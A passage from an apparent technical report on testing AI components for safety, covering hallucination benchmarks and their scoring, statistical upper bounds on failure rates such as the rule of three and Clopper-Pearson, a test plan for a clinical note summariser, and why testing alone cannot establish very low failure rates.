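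Consistent answers may still be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it returned 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1. Metamorphic tests can also miss such errors, because a model that makes the same mistake for every wording passes.

A test suite can also use repeated runs in its scoring. Artificial Analysis runs a set of 80 data-analysis tasks five times and gives credit only for tasks the model gets right every time. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts would pass 59% of the tasks if its failures fell at random, and 90% if it always failed on the same tasks. For AA-Omniscience, the company uses only one run, because a sample of models had nearly the same overall score across ten repeats. A single run is reasonable for ranking models, but a stable average can hide questions whose answers change from run to run, which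 are worth finding in a safety test.

A search uses the result of each test to choose the next. A tester might take a consultation transcript, make small changes (a longer pause, a similar drug name, a correction halfway through a sentence), keep the versions that made the output worse, and change those again. To tell which versions are worse before a severe error appears, the tester needs a measure such as the number of minor errors or the probability the model assigns to a false drug name. Without such a measure, the search is no better than random testing.

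Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, applies this approach to events that unfold over time. At each step of a simulation, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a sudden movement by another vehicle. It gains reward for bringing the system closer to failure and loses reward for choosing unlikely disturbances. After many runs, it tends to find failures that need only fairly ordinary conditions, which are more useful than a crash that needs ten rare events in a row. In the junction simulation of Nascimento and colleagues, such a search would probably learn to hide the first car just before the vehicle entered the road.

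The results depend on the simulator and on how well the engineers have estimated the probability of each disturbance. A search that finds no failures may have tried the wrong inputs. Because the search mostly tries inputs close to failures, the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in use, although some methods can correct for this if they record how the search chose its inputs.

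### How scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason hallucinations persist, since developers tune their models to do well on such tests. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still put "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) made the same criticism of four other well-known benchmarks.

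The mathematics is sound, but it is less certain how much benchmark grading contributes to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove the best strategy for a given test, but they do not retrain a model under different grading and measure the change. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes, changing a benchmark's scoring affects the training reward only where the benchmark is also used as training data. Elsewhere, scoring influences models indirectly, by affecting which version developers decide to release.

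Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses k points, a model that is right with probability p gains p − k(1 − p) points on average by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k), so a model gains by answering only above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1, above 75% if it is 3, and above 90% if it is 9. (The paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust to it.

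In the latest figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, the penalty for wrong answers changed which model came first. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. Its hallucination rate, which in this test means the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was 11%. The other values in the table are calculated from these figures and are approximate.

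| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or only partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. The comparison at higher penalties is a little unfair to it, because models were told to answer only if they were confident but weren't told the penalty. Fable 5.1 might have declined more often if it had been told the penalty was 9.

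Two models can be equally accurate but hallucinate at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference description on 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer much more often.

Each of the usual alternatives to accuracy has a loophole. A model can get a very low hallucination rate by refusing nearly everything. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably ranks there because it declines to answer. Refusing every question gives a net score of zero, which would have placed fourth among the 36 models tested at the benchmark's launch. SimpleQA Verified uses a score called F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted. Under this formula,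 a guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F1 of 56% can therefore raise its score by guessing whenever it is more than 28% confident.

None of these scores weights errors by harm, so an incorrect year for a philosopher's phrase lowers the score as much as an incorrect dose. Kalai and colleagues rejected penalties based on real harm as impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the application and its users. That objection is much weaker for a component with one known use. If a clinic decides that a false drug entry does 999 times as much harm as a correct entry does good, the program should write the entry only when it is at least 99.9% sure.

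### Facts seen once in training

Building on earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model will make errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. A statistical result called the Good-Turing estimate then gives about a 20% chance that the next birthday drawn from the same source is missing from the training text. A model that has learned to imitate the source will also produce birthdays for people whose birthdays weren't in the text, and nearly all of these will be wrong because the model has no information about them. A newly trained model should therefore make errors on at least about 20% of birthdays.

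The exact version says that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer only once, and w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays, w is 364. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With one million examples, the third term alone lowers the bound by 12 percentage points.

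The bound rests on strong assumptions. The correct answer to each question must be random and independent of every other answer, and the questions in use must come from the same distribution as those in training. The proof also assumes that the training text has no errors, though errors would probably only make the model hallucinate more. Most importantly, δ must be small. It usually is after the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, but later training often changes it. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, which is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large.

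Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, removed some of these conditions. Working with Kalai and Vempala's original version, they showed that a model that produces any statements outside its training text will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They also showed that more training text cannot solve the problem by itself as long as the model keeps producing new statements. But they kept the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is wrong for most questions that matter in medicine. A pharmacist who has never read the dose of a new drug can often make a fair guess from similar drugs, and a model might do the same.

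The theorem gives a minimum error rate for a newly trained model, but someone deploying a finished product needs a maximum for safety purposes. The theorem is more useful for deciding what to test. Kalai and Vempala point out that no such statistical minimum applies to facts that the training text repeats, such as the titles of published papers, or to facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. A test suite should therefore group its questions by how rarely people write the fact down, and report results for each group separately.

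Testers can seldom search a commercial model's training text to count how often a fact appears, so they need a substitute, such as the number of web pages that mention the fact or the number of prescriptions for a drug. FACTS Parametric includes only answers that Wikipedia supports, which probably leaves out many of the rarest facts.

The strata also need weights. Suppose a model is wrong on 0.1% of questions about common drugs and 8% of questions about rare ones. If rare drugs make up 5% of real questions, the overall error rate is about 0.5%. A suite with equal numbers of both would give 4%, and a suite with common drugs only would give 0.1%.

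This argument applies much less to a summariser, which is given the source document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must add to or contradict a document when its output could be checked against that document. Rarity may still matter in a different way, for example if the summariser replaces an unusual drug name with a similar-looking common one.

### Suites in use in 2026

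AA-Omniscience is one of the few prominent test suites that subtract points for wrong answers. Its original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

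At launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version. In October, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and replaced that version with one of 3,000 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the new version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

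A higher net score can come from more knowledge or from fewer wrong guesses, and for some models the gain has come mostly from knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the original questions correctly and, by arithmetic, about 31% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly and about 24% incorrectly. The share of wrong answers among the questions each model did not get right rose from about half to nearly three quarters, so Fable 5.1 has more knowledge but is more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

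Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified by selecting 1,000 of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They removed wrong reference answers and a great deal of repetition, including most of 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Models have improved quickly on this test too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, lists a score of 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a best score so far of 94% (*Gemini 3.1 Pro*).

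According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, models used to vary enormously in how often they declined to answer the test's 1,000 questions. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added a sentence to the instructions to discourage declining and retired the older scores. The new scores compare models' knowledge more fairly, but they no longer measure confident error, because the test doesn't show whether a model declines when it should.

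Clinical suites come closer to measuring severe errors. NOHARM, the suite Wu and colleagues used, consists of real requests for specialist advice, with possible recommendations that doctors rated for harm. It can therefore penalise a model for omitting a necessary test as well as for recommending a dangerous drug, which matters because omissions made up most of the severe errors it detected.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues tried a cheaper method in which grader models assigned a harm level to each hallucination and omission. The graders were small models, and they disagreed even on the simpler question of whether an answer recommended home care, a visit to a doctor, or tests and specialists. Their agreement on that question averaged 0.118, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so their harm ratings probably deserve little trust.

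### A specification for a note summariser

Suppose a group of surgeries wants to test the program that turns a consultation transcript into a draft note. Each note is one demand. A note counts as a failure if it contains at least one severe error or omission that isn't marked as doubtful. The testers rate errors using the World Health Organization's harm classes, assuming that nobody corrects the note before another doctor acts on it. They treat errors in the "severe" and "death" classes as severe and record milder ones separately.

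The suite has two parts, and the team never adds their results together. The first is a random sample of 3,000 transcripts from the surgeries' own consultations, with one note from each. The second searches for errors using 1,300 items aimed at the listed hazards. All the numbers in this specification are illustrative.

| Stratum of the hunt | Example | Hazard | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug mentioned but not taken | The patient's husband takes apixaban | False medication | 200 |
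| Rare or similar drug names | Hydroxyzine, which resembles hydralazine | Wrong medication | 200 |
| Information never given | A drug with no dose | Invented dose | 200 |
| False premise | A form asks why the patient stopped a drug she never took | False history | 100 |
| Important detail mentioned once | Chest pain, in a long visit about a knee | Missed warning sign | 200 |
| Paired transcripts | "Some bleeding" and "no bleeding" | Reversed finding | 300 (150 pairs) |
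| No usable speech | An empty transcript, or only "Thank you for watching" | Invented consultation | 100 |

The team runs each hunted item five times at the product's normal settings, producing 6,500 notes. An error with an elicitation probability of 20% has a 67% chance of appearing at least once in five runs. Whenever a severe error appears, the team runs that item another 50 times to see how often it recurs.

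Grading is the main expense. When hunting for errors, the testers know what trap each transcript contains, so a program can search the notes for it. Doctors then read every note the program flags and a random tenth of the rest. The sampled transcripts have no known trap, so two doctors independently compare each of the 3,000 notes with its transcript, and a third settles disagreements. That is nearly seven times the 450 notes that doctors checked for Asgari and colleagues.

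If the program marks a passage as unclear and asks the doctor to check it, the team doesn't count an error. But a program could pass by marking everything, so the team also counts unnecessary marks. The program fails if they appear in more than 5% of the sampled notes.

Before testing begins, the team commits in writing to a sample of 3,000 notes, whatever the results along the way. If the sample contains no severe errors, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 0.1%. If it contains one, the bound is 0.16%. The stated confidence would be wrong if the team could stop after a good run or keep adding notes until the bound looked acceptable. Any change to the program requires a fresh sample.

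The hunt for severe errors has a looser stopping rule because it doesn't produce a bound on their probability. Testers write new items for a stratum 50 at a time until a batch reveals no new kind of severe error. Any severe error they find blocks the release until the team fixes it or adds a safeguard against it.

Even if the doctors found no failures in the sample, the surgeries would have far less evidence than they need. The limit in the earlier example was one false drug entry per 50,000 consultations. To support that limit by random sampling alone, the doctors would have to read about 150,000 notes without finding a failure.

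## The case for bounding failure rates by testing on representative inputs

The figure of 150,000 notes comes from an argument that engineers used long before they worked with neural networks. If testers draw inputs at random from real use and grade the outputs correctly, they can use the number of failures to bound how often the component fails in use. Testers don't need to know how the component works, just as a pollster can measure support for a party without knowing why people vote for it, so a hospital could test a product whose vendor reveals nothing about it.

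### Why an opaque component is no obstacle

Any component has some probability p of failing on a demand drawn from real use. If testers draw n such demands independently, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and this distribution depends only on n and p. A neural network and a page of hand-written rules with the same p would fail tests equally often, so a bound valid for the rules is also valid for the network.

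Software can have a failure probability even if the same input in the same state always gives the same output, because which input arrives next is a matter of chance. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that some faults will remain in any learned component, and that engineers can estimate the probability of meeting an input that activates one. A bound on the failure probability also covers a language model's random choice of words at its normal settings.

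The test size needed for the bound described here does not depend on the number of possible inputs, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Tests need to be large only when the target failure rate is low. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that conventional sampling needs very large tests for image classifiers because the number of possible inputs is astronomically large, but that is wrong for this bound.

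The bound depends on the test data. Kläs and colleagues require that the developers have not used the data to build the component, that its inputs represent the intended use, and that its labels (the answers recorded as correct) are right. The last two conditions are often hard to meet.

### The bound when nothing fails

Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

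(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Any larger p would make a clean run even less likely, so the tester rules those values out with 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table shows roughly how many tests it takes to reach a given 95% upper bound when zero, one or two tests fail.

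| Target failure probability | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

A test that allows no failures will often reject components that meet the target. A component whose true failure probability is half the target would pass only 22% of the time, and one whose failure probability is a tenth of the target would still fail the test about one time in four. To pass 95% of the time, a component would need a failure probability nearly 60 times lower than the target.

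### The bound when some tests fail

Testers can be more lenient by running a larger test and allowing a few failures. If k of the n tests fail, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n, and the left side is the probability of k failures or fewer. When k is zero, only (1 − p)ⁿ remains, as before. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. The true confidence is never lower than the stated level, and is usually a little higher because failures come in whole numbers.

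Statistical software can solve the equation. For rare failures, the answer is close to a constant divided by n. The constant is 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 17 for ten. A test of 17,000 demands with at most ten failures therefore supports a target failure rate of one in 1,000. A component that fails half as often as the target allows would pass that test about three times in four.

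In an invented example from Kläs and colleagues, a car's sign recogniser may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning. Misses with a warning don't count, so the limit bounds confident errors. To pass with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 test images of stop signs, the recogniser can have at most 148 unwarned misses. A recogniser exactly at the limit would average 200. The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but successive frames from one drive would not be.

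They also allow for imperfect tests. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, they assume that every wrong label hides a miss, which lowers the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63. If 0.05% of real use lies outside the conditions the test represents, they assume that the recogniser always fails there, which lowers the limit for the test from 0.2% to about 0.15%. The result is still an upper bound, but it is only as reliable as the estimates of those two percentages.

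### One clinical study, three possible units

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, and their doctors found 191 hallucinations in 12,999 sentences. Most of the experiments tested a different prompt or workflow for GPT-4 on consultations from PriMock, a public collection of mock primary-care visits. At least two doctors compared each note with its transcript, for £5 per note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

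The 1.47% hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues reported is the lowest in the range that the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives for medical summaries. The highest is 61.6%. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies of such summaries, only one of which analysed the risk to patients, so Asgari and colleagues were unusual in grading severity.

After separating major errors from minor ones, they graded the major errors by likely harm, in five classes called minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. "Major" therefore has two meanings in the paper. As a class of harm, it includes the death of one patient, while catastrophic means death or lasting severe injury for several. They then combined the class with a grade for likelihood. The lowest likelihood grade covers everything below 1%, so a scale like this can't show whether severe errors are rare enough. An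 error in one note per 200 and an error in one note per million would get the same grade, and if the consequence is catastrophic, their risk matrix scores both at 3 out of 5.

Sampling theory can bound a failure rate even when testing finds no failures. If the doctors had found no hallucinations in the top class, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 3/12,999, or about 2.3 per 10,000 sentences.

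This figure assumes that the sentences are independent, but those in one note come from the same patient, the same transcript and the same run of the model. If the model wrongly lists apixaban under current medication, it may repeat the error in the plan. Errors then cluster, so 29 clean sentences from one note (the average length) are weaker evidence than 29 from separate consultations. A common correction divides the number of sentences by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sentences per note and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same note. If ρ were only 0.1, the 12,999 sentences would be equivalent to about 3,400 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 9 per 10,000. In the extreme case, where an error in one sentence means errors in every sentence of that note, each note counts as one observation and the bound is 67 per 10,000 sentences, 29 times the first figure. When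 a class has no observed cases, ρ can't be estimated from the data for that class.

Counting notes instead of sentences avoids this problem. With no failures in 450 notes, the upper bound is 0.66%, or about one note in 150. The figure of 2.3 per 10,000 sentences is not really stronger, because at 29 sentences a note it comes to almost the same share of notes.

But the 450 notes aren't independent draws either. Asgari and colleagues reused the same 25 consultations across experiments. Clinicians wrote the notes in one experiment, and in another a model tried to correct a note that already contained errors. A surgery would install only one version of the software, and each version wrote just 25 notes.

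| Unit | Number with no failure | 95% upper bound | What the bound assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 12,999 | 0.023% of sentences | Errors in one note are unrelated |
| Note | 450 | 0.66% of notes | All 18 experiments tested one system, and repeated consultations count as new ones |
| Note from one version | 25 | 11% of notes | The 25 consultations are a random sample of real use |

Asgari and colleagues revised their prompts and reduced major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to zero, writing that they had eliminated them "completely". Even if the 25 consultations had been a random sample of real ones, up to 11% of notes produced with the revised prompts could still contain a major omission. The revised prompts also produced two major hallucinations. If these were in separate notes, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of notes with a major hallucination is 23%.

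Even these bounds are too favourable, because the researchers adjusted the prompts on the same consultations and then picked the best versions. If all 18 versions left a major omission in 11% of notes and failed independently, there would still be a 60% chance that at least one of them had no major omissions in 25 notes. A valid bound for the chosen version would need new consultations. Reusing the old ones was sensible for comparing prompts, which was the aim of the study.

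### Why a low error rate doesn't tighten the bound

If two components are run on the same number of tests and no severe error is observed in either, the bound on the severe error rate is the same for both, even if one makes fewer errors overall.

This is because the rate of severe errors is the overall error rate times the share of errors that are severe. In the clinical study, the error rate was 191/12,999. If none of the 191 errors were in the most severe class, the rule of three would limit that class's share of errors to about 3/191. The 191 cancels out when the two are multiplied, which leaves a limit of about 3/12,999. A better program with only 19 errors in the same size sample would have about a tenth of the error rate, but 19 errors are much weaker evidence about the share that is severe, so the limit on that share would be about ten times higher and the product would still be about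 3/12,999.

A low error rate would help testers bound the rate of severe errors if they already knew what share of errors are severe, for example from an older version of the program. But they would have to assume that this share stays the same between versions. That assumption seems unsafe, because in Wang's comparison of language models, two models with identical error rates had very different shares of severe errors.

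Testers who want a bound for a severity class should therefore choose n for that class alone. If they report several classes and want 95% confidence in all the bounds at once, each bound needs a higher confidence level. With five classes, 99% for each is enough, which raises the number of tests by about half.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues propose a way to get more information from each labelled input when the component is a classifier, such as an image recogniser. It has four steps:

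1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. To choose the size, the testers measure how close together inputs with different correct answers lie in the existing data, and make the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate the share of real use that falls in each cell from a sample of operational data.
3. Estimate the probability of misclassification in each cell by giving the component many random inputs from it.
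4. Multiply each cell's misclassification probability by its share of use, and add up the results.

The overall misclassification probability is λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of use in cell i and λᵢ is the misclassification probability there. Suppose 70% of use falls in cells with an error rate of 0.1%, 25% in cells with a rate of 1%, and 5% in cells with a rate of 10%. The overall rate is 0.07% + 0.25% + 0.5% = 0.82%, and the least-used cells contribute most of it. An upper bound on λ adds a margin for uncertainty in the estimates.

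Dividing the inputs into cells is useful because testers assume that neighbouring inputs share a correct answer, so one human label can grade thousands of machine-made variants. The division doesn't tighten a bound by itself. If no test fails and the testers assume nothing about how failures are spread, their best option is to test each cell in proportion to its use, which gives the same 3/n bound as an ordinary random sample of n inputs.

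This assumption can hide errors. In the first demonstration, Dong and colleagues divided a square into 62,500 cells and had a classifier label points in it. The classifier got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, but the cell method estimated a misclassification probability of only 0.49%. The two figures should have been close if the test points represented real use, as the method assumes its data do. Dong and colleagues take results like this as a sign that the classifier copes well with small changes to its inputs. Another likely cause is that when a cell contains no labelled data, the method treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct, so it records no error even if the classifier is wrong throughout the cell. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest paying people to label more inputs.

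The published upper bounds for this demonstration also look too low. The method's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. With the variance listed in the results, the upper bound should be about 0.88%, but the paper gives 0.4899%. Adding 1.96 times the variance instead of its square root produces the published figure, so either the table mislabels standard deviations as variances or the bound is wrong.

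Images pose a different difficulty for the method because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A square has two dimensions, while the underwater images in one of the case studies have 256 × 256 × 3, or nearly 200,000. Nobody could test all the cells or collect enough data to estimate how much each is used. Dong and colleagues instead train a neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the distribution of use in that smaller space. They then test the classifier on slightly altered versions of randomly selected images.

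Dong and colleagues applied this version to two standard image collections (handwritten digits and small photographs), a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise objects such as pipes and a docking cage, and a real wheeled robot that read traffic signs. In each case, the estimates stabilised as the number of sampled images grew. Training on deliberately altered images improved the estimated reliability for both image collections and the underwater vehicle. For the robot, the same training cut average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make a classifier less reliable overall. The studies show that the calculation is feasible and can be used to compare two ways of training a model. However, Dong and colleagues didn't check the estimates against failures counted over long periods of use.

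The workarounds make a safety bound depend on more assumptions. Simple random testing assumes representative, independent inputs and correct grading. The cell method makes seven assumptions, including, in the version for images, that errors in the estimated distribution of use are small enough to ignore. It is also hard to see how the method could work for medical transcripts, because two transcripts that differ only in "is" and "isn't" can need opposite notes.

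### Rates within reach

The cost of grading usually limits simple random testing. A transcription service with ten million recordings a day has plenty of inputs to sample. But if two doctors each check every sampled note for £5, as in the clinical study, a test that finds no failures costs £30,000 for a target rate of one in 1,000, not counting the cost of settling disagreements. A target of one in 10,000 costs £300,000, and one in a million costs £30 million. The developers would have to pay again after every update that might change the outputs.

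Random testing is therefore practical down to about one severe error in 1,000 demands when experts must grade every output. One in 10,000 is possible for a widely sold product that seldom changes. Where grading costs little, as it may for stop signs, 100,000 tests with no severe errors give a 95% bound of about one in 33,000. Millions of tests would require automatic grading, and a grader that misses severe errors would make the bound too optimistic. Demonstrating the surgeries' limit of one false drug entry per 50,000 consultations would cost at least £1.5 million for a single version.

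## The case that testing alone is not enough and prior evidence must be added

Testing to the surgeries' limit would be expensive but possible, whereas no budget would cover testing to aviation's strictest limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, establishing that limit with 95% confidence requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. This would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines.

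Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, and that engineers who want to claim such rates need other reasons to trust the system. Later researchers worked out how to combine those reasons with test results. But it is hard to say what those reasons could be for a neural network.

### Why longer tests do not close the gap

The limit of one in a billion has a practical basis. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

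In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

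Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be run quickly in a test. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at a tenth of a second per input saves no time. If a system handled only one input a day, testing at that speed would take 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. A note summariser is closer to this case, because one surgery needs only a few notes an hour and a data centre could produce thousands in that time. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also decide whether each output is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

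Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the length of a test then mattered less than whether its equipment and its judgements of which results were correct could be trusted.

Repairing every fault that testing reveals does not solve the problem either, because frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones are rarer. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testing would probably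 never reveal most of those faults, but together they could still matter to a manufacturer with many thousands of customers.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to describe the problem in Bayesian terms. An assessor first sets a prior, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test results to give the posterior, the assessor's belief after the test. Unlike the confidence level of an ordinary bound, the posterior directly gives the probability that this particular system is good enough.

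Under a prior meant to represent complete ignorance of the failure rate, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a probability of T/(T + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures.

The result for demands is almost the same. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the probability that the next m demands will all be clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 30,000 clean notes, the next 3,000 have a 91% chance of all being clean, but the chance is only about 50% for the next 30,000, which a large group of surgeries might write in a few weeks.

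The even chance depends on how one represents ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 71%. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that people could quibble over this choice, but said such quibbles could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours after testing for only a thousand hours. The assessor can do so only by more or less believing it before the test starts.

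### The mileage of self-driving cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same kind of calculation for cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reproduces their main figures. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher.

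A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers will probably have deaths during such a test, and it will then need to drive many more miles. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 5 billion miles just to show that it was safer.

When Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads, about 7% of the 275 million. Even with no deaths, that distance would only show that the death rate was below about 14 times the human rate. Driverless fleets have grown a lot since 2020, and a large operator could probably now reach 275 million miles, though 5 billion is still far off. The system's safety must also stay the same over those miles, which is hard to argue when the company keeps updating its software.

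Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation by 2020. That would be enough if simulated miles were as informative as real ones, but a simulator can only include the hazards its makers thought of. Developers can measure the rate of minor crashes much sooner than the rate of deaths, but to infer the death rate from it, they have to assume what share of crashes are fatal. Inferring the rate of severe errors in medical notes from the overall error rate likewise requires assuming what share of errors are severe.

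### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results show. They may have reviewed the code line by line, proved some of its properties mathematically, or built similar systems that worked well for decades. Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical software, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its specification. Software-related accidents came from wrong specifications, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. This record suggests that conventional methods of checking software work very well, although testing each system could not have shown this.

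In a longer report from the same year, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe what such evidence is worth. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults. Testing then has to deal only with the remaining 5%, and n clean hours can support a prediction of about 10n more, instead of an even chance of n. (The factor of ten is a rough guide, since it depends on the strength of the prior and the confidence wanted.)

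The prediction can also cover the product's life one period at a time. If a new aircraft type will fly for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to approve that year. The first year's flying then becomes evidence for the second, when there are more aircraft. This keeps the amount of evidence needed at each stage manageable, although there is less statistical evidence of safety for the first passengers than for later ones.

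Littlewood and Strigini were less optimistic about how much other evidence could add. If all n systems built with a development method have succeeded, and the assessor initially knew nothing about how good the method was, the probability that the next system also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, so the next system still has an 8% chance of missing its target. A mathematical proof also leaves doubt, because it can contain a mistake and the formal description it covers may differ from the system in use. They expected a good development record and long failure-free testing together to give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

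Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the lowest failure probability anyone can justify depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing, and that it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system. They deny having set a numerical limit in their 1993 paper, which people often cite as saying that nobody can justify a failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 per demand.

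### The least favourable conclusion

To use Bayes' theorem in the ordinary way, an assessor needs a complete prior, which assigns a plausibility to every possible failure probability. Few people could defend such a prior. They might choose a convenient curve that roughly fits their opinion, but it would contain many assumptions they never meant to make. Those assumptions can determine the result when the data contain no failures, though they would hardly matter if there were plenty.

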